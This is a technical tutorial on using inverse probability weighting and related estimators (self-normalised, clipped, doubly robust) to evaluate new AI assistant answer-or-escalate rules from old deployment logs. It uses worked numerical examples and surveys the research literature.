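# Estimating the Effect of a New AI Decision Rule from Old Deployment Logs by Inverse Probability Weighting

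## What old logs can say about a new rule, and how weighting works

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) is a statistical method for estimating a population average from records that over-represent some members and under-represent others. The analyst weights each record in inverse proportion to the probability that it entered the data. Survey statisticians have used the idea since the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers use it to estimate how well a new decision rule would perform, using only records from an older rule.

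Developers of AI assistants meet this problem whenever they change how an assistant handles difficult requests. The assistant can answer, refuse, or escalate (hand the request to a human). The rules for choosing change often, and some have serious consequences. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a higher-stakes escalation rule, under which the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

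The developer of a rule like that would like to know what it will do before it goes live. A randomised experiment would give the cleanest answer, but it exposes real users to an unchecked rule. The developer already has a log of past requests, each with the old system's decision and the result. But if the old system escalated a request, nobody knows what would have happened had it answered. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the same problem in two other settings. An advertiser learns only whether a user clicked on the ads that appeared, and a hospital learns only how patients fared under the treatment they received.

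### The terms and an example

Suppose an assistant has handled 10,000 requests. The *context* of a request is all the information available to the system when it decided, such as the conversation so far and any risk scores. For simplicity, assume that the only part of the context that matters is a risk label, with 8,000 requests labeled low-risk and 2,000 labeled high-risk. The *decision* is the action whose effect the developer wants to estimate, here either answering or escalating. The *outcome* is the measured result of the decision, recorded as 1 if the request was resolved without harm and 0 if not.

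A policy is any rule, possibly a random one, that turns contexts into decisions. The *logging policy* is the old one, whose decisions filled the logs. In the example it escalates a low-risk request with probability 0.05 and a high-risk request with probability 0.50. The *candidate policy* is the proposed rule that has not yet gone live, and a *policy value* is the average outcome if a given policy handled all requests in the population of interest. Finally, the *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy made a particular decision in a particular context. (Papers in this field often write "action" or "treatment" for the decision, "reward" for the outcome, "behaviour policy" for the logging policy and "target policy" for the candidate.)

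| Risk | Old decision | Propensity | Requests | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer | 0.95 | 7,600 | 0.90 | 6,840 |
| Low | Escalate | 0.05 | 400 | 0.95 | 380 |
| High | Answer | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 400 |
| High | Escalate | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 |

The counts match the probabilities exactly, though in a real log they would match only approximately. The old policy produced these outcomes, so its value is just its observed success rate, which is 8,320 successes in 10,000 requests, or 0.832.

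A well-kept log has columns for the context, the decision, the outcome and the propensity. *Double Clipping* (2023), a paper on making weighted estimates less noisy, includes the old policy's probabilities in its definition of the data set. Many real logs lack the propensity column, which causes much of the practical difficulty. For now, we assume the column is there.

### Why the raw averages mislead

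The obvious comparison in such a log is between the requests that the assistant escalated and those it answered. Of the 1,400 escalated requests, 1,080 succeeded, a rate of 0.771. Of the 8,600 answered requests, 7,240 succeeded, a rate of 0.842. Escalation appears to lower the success rate by seven percentage points.

It does the opposite. Among low-risk requests escalation raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95, and among high-risk requests from 0.40 to 0.70. The raw averages come out the wrong way round because the old assistant sent its hardest cases to humans: about 71% of the escalated requests are high-risk, against 12% of the answered ones. The humans did better than the assistant on both kinds of request and got a much worse mix of them. (Statisticians know the pattern as Simpson's paradox.)

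The same thing happens in systems that choose between models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a component that assigns each query to one of several language models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs because of the queries it received. Collecting more data routed in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

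Candidate A escalates every high-risk request and answers every low-risk one. Averaging outcomes over only the logged requests on which the old assistant did what A would do overestimates A's success rate, because high-risk requests are harder and that sample has too few of them. The sample contains 7,600 answered low-risk requests and 1,000 escalated high-risk ones, with 7,540 successes in total, a rate of 0.877. Every outcome in it is one that A would have produced, but the old assistant agreed with A on 95% of low-risk requests and only half of high-risk ones. High-risk requests therefore make up 12% of the sample when they should make up 20%.

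### What the weights do

Weighting corrects the mix by giving each logged request a *weight*, which is the candidate policy's probability of the logged decision divided by that decision's propensity. Candidate A always answers low-risk requests, so an answered low-risk request has weight 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A always escalates high-risk requests, so an escalated high-risk request has weight 1/0.50, or 2. Low-risk requests that the old assistant escalated and high-risk requests that it answered have weight 0, because A would never have made those decisions.

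To estimate the value of candidate A, we multiply each outcome by its weight and average over all requests. The 6,840 successes among answered low-risk requests count as 7,200, and the 700 successes among escalated high-risk requests count as 1,400. That makes 8,600 successes in 10,000 requests, for an estimated value of 0.86. The old policy's value is 0.832, so the estimated gain is 280 more requests resolved without harm per 10,000.

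Dividing by the propensity corrects for how often the old policy made each decision. The old assistant in effect tossed a coin for each high-risk request and escalated it on heads, so the 1,000 requests it escalated are a fair sample of all 2,000. Each one gets a weight of 2, counting for itself and for a similar request that the assistant didn't escalate. The assistant answered 95% of low-risk requests, so each answered request gets a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The less often the old policy made a decision, the larger the weight. In both groups the propensity times the weight is 1, so the old policy's preference cancels out, leaving the mix of requests that arrived with the decisions A would have made.

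The candidate rule can also be random. If a rule escalated high-risk requests with probability 0.80, the escalated ones would get a weight of 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, and the answered ones 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. If it treated low-risk requests as A does, its estimated value would be 0.848. The same 10,000 rows can be used to evaluate any number of proposed rules by changing only the numerators of the weights. Weighting the log gives 0.90 for a rule that escalates everything and 0.80 for a rule that answers everything. The estimated benefit of escalation is therefore ten points, whereas the raw averages indicated a loss of seven. Escalating everything scores higher than candidate A, but it also gives human reviewers 10,000 requests to handle instead of 2,000, and the outcome as defined here does not account for their time.

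With two risk groups, an analyst could do without weights by looking up the success rate for each group and decision, then combining them to get the same 8,600 (8,000 × 0.90 + 2,000 × 0.70). This stops working when the context is a whole conversation, because hardly any two conversations are alike and there are no groups to average within. The weight still needs only one number from the old system for each decision, the propensity, however long the conversation is.

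### What has to be true

The figure of 0.86 depends on four assumptions, and the arithmetic will run happily without any of them.

Each propensity must be the actual probability with which the old assistant chose the logged action in that context. If the propensity is too low, the weight will be too large, and vice versa. A system that drew its decisions at random and stored the probabilities it used meets this requirement automatically.

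The old policy must have had some chance of making every decision that the candidate would make, a condition called *overlap*. If the old assistant had never escalated a high-risk request, the log would contain no such cases to weight. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) requires a stronger condition, that the old policy give every action a non-zero probability in every situation. That is the safe condition for someone who wants to evaluate arbitrary proposals later. But candidate A never escalates low-risk requests, so we could still evaluate A if the old assistant had never escalated them either.

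Weighting also assumes that there is no *hidden confounder*, meaning something absent from the logs that influenced both the old decision and the outcome. The coin-toss argument works only if the escalated high-risk requests resemble the answered ones. Suppose the old assistant escalated the requests with the most alarming attached files, and the log does not store those files. The escalated half would then be harder than the answered half, and doubling it would overcount the hard requests. This assumption is the most worrying one when the old system did not randomise, because it can fail without leaving any sign in the log.

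Lastly, the decision on one request must not affect the outcome of another. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) mentions competition for resources as one way this can fail, and here requests compete for human reviewers. The old policy sent them 1,400 requests, and candidate A would send 2,000, an increase of 43%. If longer queues make reviewers slower or more careless, the success rate of 0.70 for escalated high-risk requests, measured under the old workload, may not hold under A. In this example, A stays ahead of the old policy as long as that rate remains above 0.56. But the logs cannot show where the rate would settle, so a developer has to ask the people who run the review team.

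### Where the idea came from

Inverse probability weighting began in survey sampling. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave a general technique for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. If surveyors visit one household in ten in a city and one in a hundred in the countryside, each urban household they visit counts ten times and each rural one a hundred times. In a survey, statisticians know these probabilities because they design the sample.

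Rosenbaum and Rubin applied the probability of selection to the study of cause and effect, in settings such as medicine where treated and untreated people differ from the start. They described estimating causal effects as a missing-data problem, because each person has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and researchers can observe only one of them. They called the probability of treatment, given what the researcher has observed about a person, the propensity score, and proved that adjusting for it removes the bias due to everything observed. They used the score to match and group people rather than to weight them. They called treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" when overlap holds and there is no hidden confounder, and pointed out that researchers know the propensity score in a randomised trial but almost never outside one.

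In machine learning, this kind of estimation is called off-policy evaluation. Precup and colleagues applied the ratio of new to old probabilities to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over a sequence of actions. Later work on advertising and web content focused on single decisions, a setting called the contextual bandit, which is closest to the running example. Dudík and colleagues credited the weighting to Horvitz and Thompson and explained their extension of it with the example of a survey in which some people do not respond. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, studied advertising logs that lacked the old system's probabilities and estimated those probabilities from the logs.

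Applications to language-model assistants are recent and still small. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) had 280 rated replies from seven students' use of a health-coaching assistant. They reconstructed the propensities with fitted classifiers and estimated how the assistant would do if it always or never used tools such as web search. On a combined score that included user satisfaction, always using tools did better, 0.304 to 0.044, although the 95% intervals overlap. On a narrower score, built from tool results and signs of engagement, never using tools did better, 0.328 to 0.229. Seven users are too few to settle which policy is better, and the answer also changed with the outcome the researchers chose to average.

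## Choosing what counts as one decision

In the running example, a decision is a single word, answer or escalate. The log also holds the text the assistant wrote and often a conversation of many turns. Before computing any weights, the developer has to settle whether to count the coarse choice, the full text of a response, or everything the assistant did in a conversation as one decision. The weight is defined the same way in each case, but its size can differ enormously.

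### Weights for labels, texts and conversations

The weights stay small for coarse decisions. Candidate A has no weight above 2. No candidate could have one above 20, because the smallest propensity in the log is 0.05.

A whole response is another matter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each from a probability distribution that depends on the context and on the tokens so far. The probability of the response is the product of these token probabilities, so the weight is a product too:

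weight = (ratio for token 1) × (ratio for token 2) × … × (ratio for the last token)

Each ratio is the candidate's probability for that token divided by the old model's. Suppose the candidate is a lightly retrained version of the old model and gives every token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the old model did. The response's weight is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000. In a log of 10,000 requests, a single success with that weight adds 1.7 to the estimated success rate, although a true success rate cannot exceed 1. A response of the same length with a ratio of 0.95 at every token gets a weight of about 0.000035, so the first response counts roughly half a billion times as much as the second, even though the two models differ by only 5% at each token. Real responses mix ratios above and below 1, which partly cancel, but the remaining imbalance still tends to grow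 with length.

The assistant makes a new decision at every turn of a conversation, and the conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its turns. The probabilities of the user's responses cancel because, given the same history, the user responds in the same way whichever policy is in charge. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for agents that work with websites and other software. The weight still grows fast with the number of turns. Suppose the old assistant tossed its coin again at each high-risk turn. A rule that answers everything matches the log of a ten-turn high-risk conversation only if the coin came up "answer" all ten times. That happens in about one in 1,024 conversations, and each matching conversation gets a weight of 1,024.

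When each turn is itself a text, the two products multiply. On four agent benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found whole-episode ratios that spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They also used weighting to rank versions of an agent that differed in how many of its actions were random. Across six comparisons, the average rank correlation with the true scores was −0.61. Self-normalised weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, averaged +0.48. But a single episode often held nearly all the weight, and they attribute the good results partly to ties from numerical rounding. Most comparisons involved only five versions, so the averages are rough.

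One fix is to weight each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot change earlier rewards. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, and a self-normalised version of this method did best among the pure weighting methods. They recommend it for short episodes and for candidates close to the old policy. Every method they tried did worse on long episodes, especially those that depend on weights. The fix does not help with an outcome such as "resolved without harm", which comes at the end of the conversation and is therefore still weighted by the product of all the ratios.

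A more drastic alternative is to treat each turn as a separate decision, with the conversation so far as its context. Each turn is then weighted by a single ratio instead of a product of ratios over turns. Ozolcer and Bae did this with their health-coaching logs, and they explicitly do not claim that the result is an unbiased estimate of long-run value. It estimates how a turn would go if the candidate took over for that turn only, in a conversation the old policy had handled until then. A candidate in real use would produce its own histories. In the health-coaching logs, tool use peaked at 70% of turns between the fifth and the tenth and fell to 26% from the fifteenth on, so a policy that always used tools would reach its late turns with a history that few logged conversations share. A rule that refuses at the first sign of risk would also produce histories that are rare in the logs, because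 some users will rephrase and others will leave.

Per-turn estimates are safest when the decision mostly settles the outcome, as handing a request to a human does. For longer interactions, *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to estimate long-run effects without multiplying weights across turns. The analyst compares how often each policy would reach a given situation and take a given action there, and uses the ratio of those two frequencies as the weight. Estimating these frequencies requires situations that recur, and whole conversations almost never do, so an analyst would have to reduce them to something like the risk label and the turn number. The estimate also remains imprecise for situations that the candidate policy reaches often but the old policy rarely reached.

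### A test on whole responses

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested weighting with the whole response as the decision. The researchers took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models, and had five policies respond to each. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were a clone (same model and instructions, different random seed), a larger Llama model, the original model with different instructions, and a deliberately unhelpful version. GPT-5 graded every response, and the researchers treated its grades as the truth. A much cheaper model also graded every response, and nearly all the methods used its grades, calibrated against a sample of GPT-5's.

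The main measure was ranking accuracy, the share of policy pairs that a method ordered correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Self-normalised weighting scored an average of 38% over 1,250 runs with different sample sizes and amounts of GPT-5 grading. Generating fresh responses from each policy and grading them, without weights, scored 94%.

Stabilising the weights raised ranking accuracy only to 47%, which Landesberg and Narayan call their main surprise. Concentrated weights had seemed the obvious cause of the low accuracy. For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size (roughly, the number of cases that determine the estimate) was under 1% of the log, or fewer than 50 responses. Smoothing the weights so that they varied gradually with the cheap model's grade raised it above 80%.

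Part of the explanation is that the weights for the policy with different instructions were nearly equal, since its effective sample size could not otherwise have reached 95%. An average with nearly equal weights is close to the plain average of the log, whichever policy is being evaluated. That also explains why the stabilised estimates did well on another measure. Leaving out the unhelpful policy, their typical error was about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, much the same as for fresh responses. The remaining policies all scored around 0.75, so an estimate close to the log's average will be nearly right about each of them but of no use for telling them apart.

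Small errors in the token probabilities are a separate problem, as the clone shows. Its probabilities are the same as the logging policy's, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%. Before stabilising, it was 26%. The researchers had recomputed the token probabilities afterwards through a hosting service, and these errors multiply over a response just as real differences between policies do.

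Better probabilities would not have been enough, according to a bound that Landesberg and Narayan derive. Take the region of responses typical of the candidate, drawn so that it contains a share α = 0.9 of the candidate's own responses. Let β be the share of *logged* responses that fall inside it. With n logged cases, the standard error of a weighted estimate is at least

σ × (α / √β) × √(1 + χ²) / √n

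where σ is the smallest amount of noise in the outcome anywhere in the region, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within it. The region supplies most of the candidate's value, but only βn logged cases carry any information about it, and smoothing the weights does not add cases.

In the experiment, β was 0.19 for the larger model, 0.26 for the unhelpful policy, 0.49 for the policy with different instructions and 0.80 for the clone. The standard error was reportedly inflated 24-fold to 61-fold for the first three and 1.9-fold for the clone. A developer would need 576 times as many logged cases to offset even a 24-fold inflation. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs alone when β is below 0.70, and only the clone met that threshold.

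The emphasis on β seems slightly misplaced. With α at 0.9, the term α/√β is about 2 for the larger model and 1.3 for the changed instructions. If the reported inflation is the product of the two terms, as in the bound, most of it comes from the mismatch inside the region. The policy with changed instructions had the best coverage of the three but the worst inflation, so a β above 0.70 doesn't guarantee a precise weighted estimate.

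Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the effects of bad probabilities from those of poor coverage. But they also ran a simulation with artificial tokens and exact weights, which ruled out bad probabilities. For medium and large differences between the policies, β fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and the typical error of weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error of fresh responses stayed near 0.01 throughout. The simulation involved no language model, so newer models will not change this result. Landesberg and Narayan say weighting may still be useful when outputs are short, when the policies are nearly identical, or when the decision is a choice between tools. A choice between answering and escalating is much like a choice between tools.

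### What a coarse decision takes for granted

If a decision is defined coarsely, as answering, refusing or escalating, the weight doesn't include the probabilities of specific texts. The estimate then treats the outcomes of the old assistant's decisions as if they were the candidate's, which assumes that each decision would have the same effects in the same context whichever system made it.

Candidate A meets this *same-effects assumption* if it changes only the choice, while the same model writes the answers and the same people handle the escalations. The assumption may not hold when developers ship a new rule together with a new model, as they often do. Suppose the new model's answers resolve 87% of low-risk requests, where the old model's resolved 90%. A's true value is then 0.836, and its gain over the old policy falls from 280 to 40 requests per 10,000, but the estimate from the weighted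 log is still 0.86. Ozolcer and Bae's approach avoids this problem by keeping the model that writes the text fixed and changing only the choice of tool and style.

Refusals are especially easy to get wrong, because two replies that both count as "refuse" can affect the reader very differently. Suppose the assistant also received 1,000 questions about doses of medicine and refused half of them at random. In 80% of the refusals it only declined, and in the other 20% it also explained how to reach a pharmacist. The bare refusals succeeded 50% of the time and those with a referral 80%, so refusals overall succeeded 56% of the time.

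A new candidate rule refuses all these questions and always uses the bare wording to keep replies short. If "refuse" counts as one decision whatever the wording, every logged refusal gets a weight of 2 and the estimated value is 0.56, but the true value is 0.50. The estimate would still be 0.56 if the candidate used entirely new wording, whether that wording calmed people down or drove them to a worse source.

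For the bare wording, the developer can fix this by splitting the decision. "Refuse without a referral" has a propensity of 0.40 and so a weight of 2.5. The log has 400 such refusals with 200 successes, which count as 500 successes in 1,000 requests after weighting, so the estimate is 0.50, the correct value. The estimate now rests on 400 cases instead of 500, a small loss for removing the error. Each further split, by tone, length or the presence of an apology, leaves fewer cases. If the developer keeps splitting until every text is its own decision, the weights become extremely large again.

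### Grouping actions without ignoring their differences

Recommender systems have a similar problem because they choose among thousands of films or products. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) proposed weighting by features of the action, such as a film's genre, instead of by the action itself. The weight becomes the candidate's probability of choosing any action with those features, divided by the old policy's. This equals the average of the individual weights in that group of actions, with each counted in proportion to the old policy's probability of choosing it, and the averaging can only reduce the variance. Overlap also has to hold only for groups, so the old system need not have recommended a particular film if it recommended others of the same kind.

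Their version of the same-effects assumption, called "no direct effect", is that once the context and the features are known, the particular action makes no further difference to the outcome. They also worked out the bias when this is false. For each pair of actions in a group, the bias depends on the product of how mixed the two are in the log, how much their effects differ, and how much their individual weights differ. In the medicine example the calculation is 0.5 (the share of requests refused) × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 2.5 = 0.06, which is the gap between 0.56 and 0.50. The difference in weights is the useful factor in practice, because if the candidate used both wordings in the old proportions, their weights would be equal and the bias would be zero, however differently the wordings worked. A developer who cannot show that all refusals are equally good may still be able to show that the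 candidate uses the same mix of wordings as before.

In simulations with 10,000 logged cases, ordinary weighting had 1.4 times the mean squared error of the grouped version when there were 10 actions and 12.4 times when there were 5,000. The grouped estimate became more accurate when Saito and Joachims hid 4 of the 20 features that determined the outcome, because the drop in variance outweighed the added bias. So the best grouping is sometimes coarser than the true one. Results were more modest on real data from a fashion website with 240 items, where the grouped estimate beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of resampled data sets when a procedure chose which features to keep. Without that procedure, the two did about equally well.

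*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023), a follow-up, weakens the assumption. It weights by group and uses a model of the outcome to correct for differences inside each group. The model can be wrong about how well refusals work in general, as long as it correctly predicts the difference between one refusal and another. In the medicine example, the model would only need to predict that a referral adds 30 percentage points. Subtracting those points from the 20% of refusals that had a referral lowers the average from 0.56 to 0.50, the correct value for a candidate that never refers anyone.

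All this assumes that someone knows which features matter. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the features from the inner layers of a model trained to predict outcomes from the log. For generated text, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, group sentences by similarity, so that each logged sentence also provides evidence about similar ones. They use the weights to learn which prompt to give a model that writes film descriptions, and require only that the old system sometimes produced sentences *similar* to the ones the new system would produce. That seems reasonable for film descriptions but is risky for refusals, because standard measures of similarity can place two texts close together when they differ only by a negation, as Liu and colleagues point out. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that"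 could wrongly be grouped together.

Sometimes the way people give feedback justifies the grouping. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) study logs in which a model offers several responses in order and a person re-ranks them. They assume that the person's preferences depend on which responses are shown, not on their order, so they can compute weights for the set of responses instead of for each ordering. If all seven possible responses are shown, there are 5,040 orderings but only one set, so every weight is 1. The assumption would fail if people tend to favour the response listed first.

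If an assistant answers, refuses or escalates, the developer can sensibly start by treating each of these as one decision, and split any that the candidate rule changes in a way users would notice. To check whether refusals need splitting, the developer can read a few dozen of the candidate's refusals beside the old ones.

### Writing down the outcome, the time window and the population

A policy value is the average of an outcome over a given period for a given set of requests. The developer should write down the outcome, period and set of requests before looking at any estimate, because each can change the answer and the developer may otherwise be tempted to choose them to get a preferred result.

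The outcome needs a definition that applies to every decision in the same way. "Resolved without harm" leaves open what to record when a user gets a refusal and never comes back. A rule that refuses often will look excellent if silence counts as success and terrible if it counts as failure. Dropping the silent cases also biases the estimate if unhappy users are the ones who leave. In Ozolcer and Bae's logs, a fifth of the turns had no rating, so they had to model which turns users rated.

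If a model grades the outcomes, its grades must mean the same thing under both policies. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a cheap grader on the logging policy's responses, and it overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest checking 50 to 200 responses from each candidate policy against the trusted measure.

The time window matters because decisions take effect at different speeds. An answer arrives in seconds, while a human reviewer may need days. Suppose one in ten of the successful escalations in the running example took longer than 24 hours. With a 24-hour window, these count as failures, and A's estimated gain falls from 280 requests per 10,000 to 248, although the service is the same. The window should be long enough for the slowest decision to take effect, and the log should exclude requests whose window hasn't ended.

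The population is the set of requests that the value is meant to describe. In the running log, 20% of requests are high-risk. If that share rose to 30% after launch and success rates stayed the same, A's value would fall from 0.86 to 0.84, but its gain over the old policy would rise from 2.8 to about 4.3 percentage points. The developer should also name in advance any groups that need their own estimates. In the health-coaching study, always using tools had a better combined score overall than never using them, but it did worse for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. The study had so few participants that this finding is little more than a reason to look at groups in larger logs.

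For candidate A, the full statement might be "the share of all October requests from adult users that would be resolved without harm, as judged by the review team seven days after each request, if candidate A chose whether to answer or escalate each one, the current model wrote the answers, and the current reviewers handled the escalations."

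## Computing the estimate when the old probabilities are known

If the log stores every propensity, several formulas can estimate the same policy value. They differ mainly in how they behave when a few weights are large. Candidate A, which escalates only the high-risk requests, has no large weights, while Candidate B, which escalates every request, has 400.

### The plain estimate and why it is unbiased

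For logged request i, let xᵢ be the context, aᵢ the decision, yᵢ the outcome and pᵢ the propensity. Let π(a | x) be the candidate's probability of making decision a in context x. With n requests in the log,

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

plain IPW estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ

where Σ adds up all n requests. This gives 0.86 for A and 0.90 for B.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the old policy could produce many such logs, the estimates from them would average out to the true policy value. To see why, take one request with context x. Let p(a | x) be the old policy's probability of decision a, and m(x, a) the average outcome of that decision in that context. The expected value of the request's weighted outcome is

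Σₐ p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × m(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) × m(x, a)

where Σₐ adds up the possible decisions. The old probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the average outcome in context x with the candidate in charge. Averaging over contexts gives the policy value. The cancellation requires overlap, since p(a | x) must not be zero where π(a | x) is positive. Using the same m(x, a) on both sides requires that there be no hidden confounder.

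The weights average 1 in expectation, which follows from the same proof with every outcome set to 1. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) build this fact into their intervals in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. The developer can also use it to check the log. In 95% of logs like this one, the average weight would fall between 0.99 and 1.01 for A, and between 0.92 and 1.08 for B. An average far outside these ranges suggests a bug or bad propensities, though an average inside them doesn't prove that the propensities are right.

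### Why candidate B is harder to value

The standard error of the plain estimate is the standard deviation of the products wᵢyᵢ divided by √n. For the same 10,000 rows, it is about 0.005 for A and 0.038 for B, seven times as large.

The old policy rarely did what B would do. It escalated only 400 of the 8,000 low-risk requests, so each of those has a weight of 20. The effective sample size measures this concentration:

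effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 10,000² / 12,421, or about 8,050, for A and 10,000² / 164,000, or about 610, for B. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is roughly the number of live requests the candidate itself would have to handle to give an equally good self-normalised estimate.

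Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a more extreme case, with 10,000 items to recommend and a candidate that chooses evenly among the best ten. If the old system chose evenly among all 10,000, every matching record has a weight of 1,000. With 1,000 records, the plain estimate then equals the number of matching successes, so it must be a whole number, although the true value is a probability. The simulated estimates clustered at zero and one. When the old system instead concentrated on ten items with high predicted success, 1,000 records gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 evenly spread ones did. But that log would be useless for evaluating a candidate that recommends other items.

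### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Most of B's standard error comes from random variation in how many low-risk requests the old policy escalated, which has little to do with how well escalation works. The old policy chose these requests at random, so it could easily have escalated 420 instead of 400. With the same 95% success rate, the plain estimate would then have been 0.938 instead of 0.90, because the 20 extra cases, each with a weight of 20, would count as 400 more requests even though the log would be no larger.

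The self-normalised estimate corrects for this by dividing by the total weight:

self-normalised estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With 420 cases the total weight is 10,400, and the estimate is 9,380 / 10,400, or 0.902. Its standard error is approximately

√[Σ wᵢ²(yᵢ − V)²] / Σ wᵢ

where V is the estimate itself. That gives 0.0095 for B, a quarter of the plain figure, and 0.0041 for A. The plain estimate can also exceed 1 in an unlucky log, whereas the self-normalised one always stays between the lowest and highest outcomes.

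The self-normalised estimate has a small bias because the total weight is random, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. Voloshin and colleagues found that it tends to be more accurate than the plain version in practice and to need less data. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant meant to keep the estimate bounded while restoring the linearity of the plain version. The paper reports better results than self-normalising, particularly when the propensities are wrong.

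A developer who must use the plain estimate can sometimes get much the same benefit by counting failures instead of successes. Estimating B's failure rate and subtracting it from 1 also gives a standard error of 0.0095, because failures are rare and so chance variation in the weights affects the estimate less. The self-normalised estimate is the same either way.

### Limiting the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit c with c:

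clipped estimate = (1/n) × Σ min(wᵢ, c) × yᵢ

Clipping the weights prevents any single request from dominating the estimate but biases it towards zero. With a limit of 10, B's standard error falls from 0.038 to 0.020, but its estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.52. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights raises the estimate to 0.87, which is still too low because the easy, low-risk requests now make up two-thirds of the weighted sample instead of four-fifths.

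The developer can still bound the error from clipping. The clipped weights average 0.6 instead of 1, and every outcome is between 0 and 1, so the missing weight could add between 0 and 0.4 to the estimate. Ignoring sampling error, B's value is between 0.52 and 0.92. Clipping makes more sense when only a few requests have extreme weights than it does here, where the large weights represent 80% of the population.

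### Adding a model of the outcome

A different approach is to fit a model q(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the context and the decision, and to average its predictions for the decisions the candidate would make:

outcome-model estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × q(xᵢ, a)

This estimate uses no weights, so it is usually stable. But it is only as accurate as the model, and more data won't fix a model that leaves out something important. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, attribute much of the bias in such estimates to the training data, which contain the old policy's decisions and often few of the decisions the candidate policy would make.

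In the running example, a model that predicts success from both the risk label and the decision gives the right values. If the developer leaves out the risk label, the model predicts 0.842 for every answer and 0.771 for every escalation, which are the misleading raw averages from the log. The estimate for B is then 0.771, and even A, at 0.828, looks slightly worse than the old policy.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

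doubly robust estimate = outcome-model estimate + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × [yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)]

The term in square brackets is the residual, which is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction. For B, escalated low-risk requests had better outcomes than the poor model predicted, which adds 0.143, and escalated high-risk requests had worse outcomes, which subtracts 0.014. The total is 0.771 + 0.143 − 0.014 = 0.90.

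If the propensities are correct and the developer fits the model on other data, this estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. A common way to do this is cross-fitting, in which the developer splits the log in two, fits a model on each half and uses it to score the other half. (The estimate is called "doubly robust" because a correct model also makes up for wrong propensities.) The weights now multiply the residuals instead of the outcomes, so even a mediocre model can reduce the noise. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, tested this on nine classification data sets, hiding all but one randomly chosen answer for each case and using the exact probabilities. Their linear outcome model was badly biased on its own, but combining it with weighting gave unbiased estimates with less error than weighting alone.

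| Estimate | A: value | A: standard error | B: value | B: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPW | 0.860 | 0.0055 | 0.900 | 0.038 |
| Self-normalised | 0.860 | 0.0041 | 0.900 | 0.0095 |
| Plain, weights clipped at 10 | 0.860 | 0.0055 | 0.520 | 0.020 |
| Outcome model with risk label | 0.860 | 0.0041 | 0.900 | 0.0092 |
| Outcome model without risk label | 0.828 | 0.0039 | 0.771 | 0.011 |
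| Doubly robust, without risk label | 0.860 | 0.0041 | 0.900 | 0.012 |

The most dangerous row is the outcome model without the risk label. Its standard errors look excellent and its values are wrong.

### Confidence intervals and when they fail

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The plain estimate gives an interval of 0.849 to 0.871 for A and 0.825 to 0.975 for B. The self-normalised estimate gives 0.881 to 0.919 for B.

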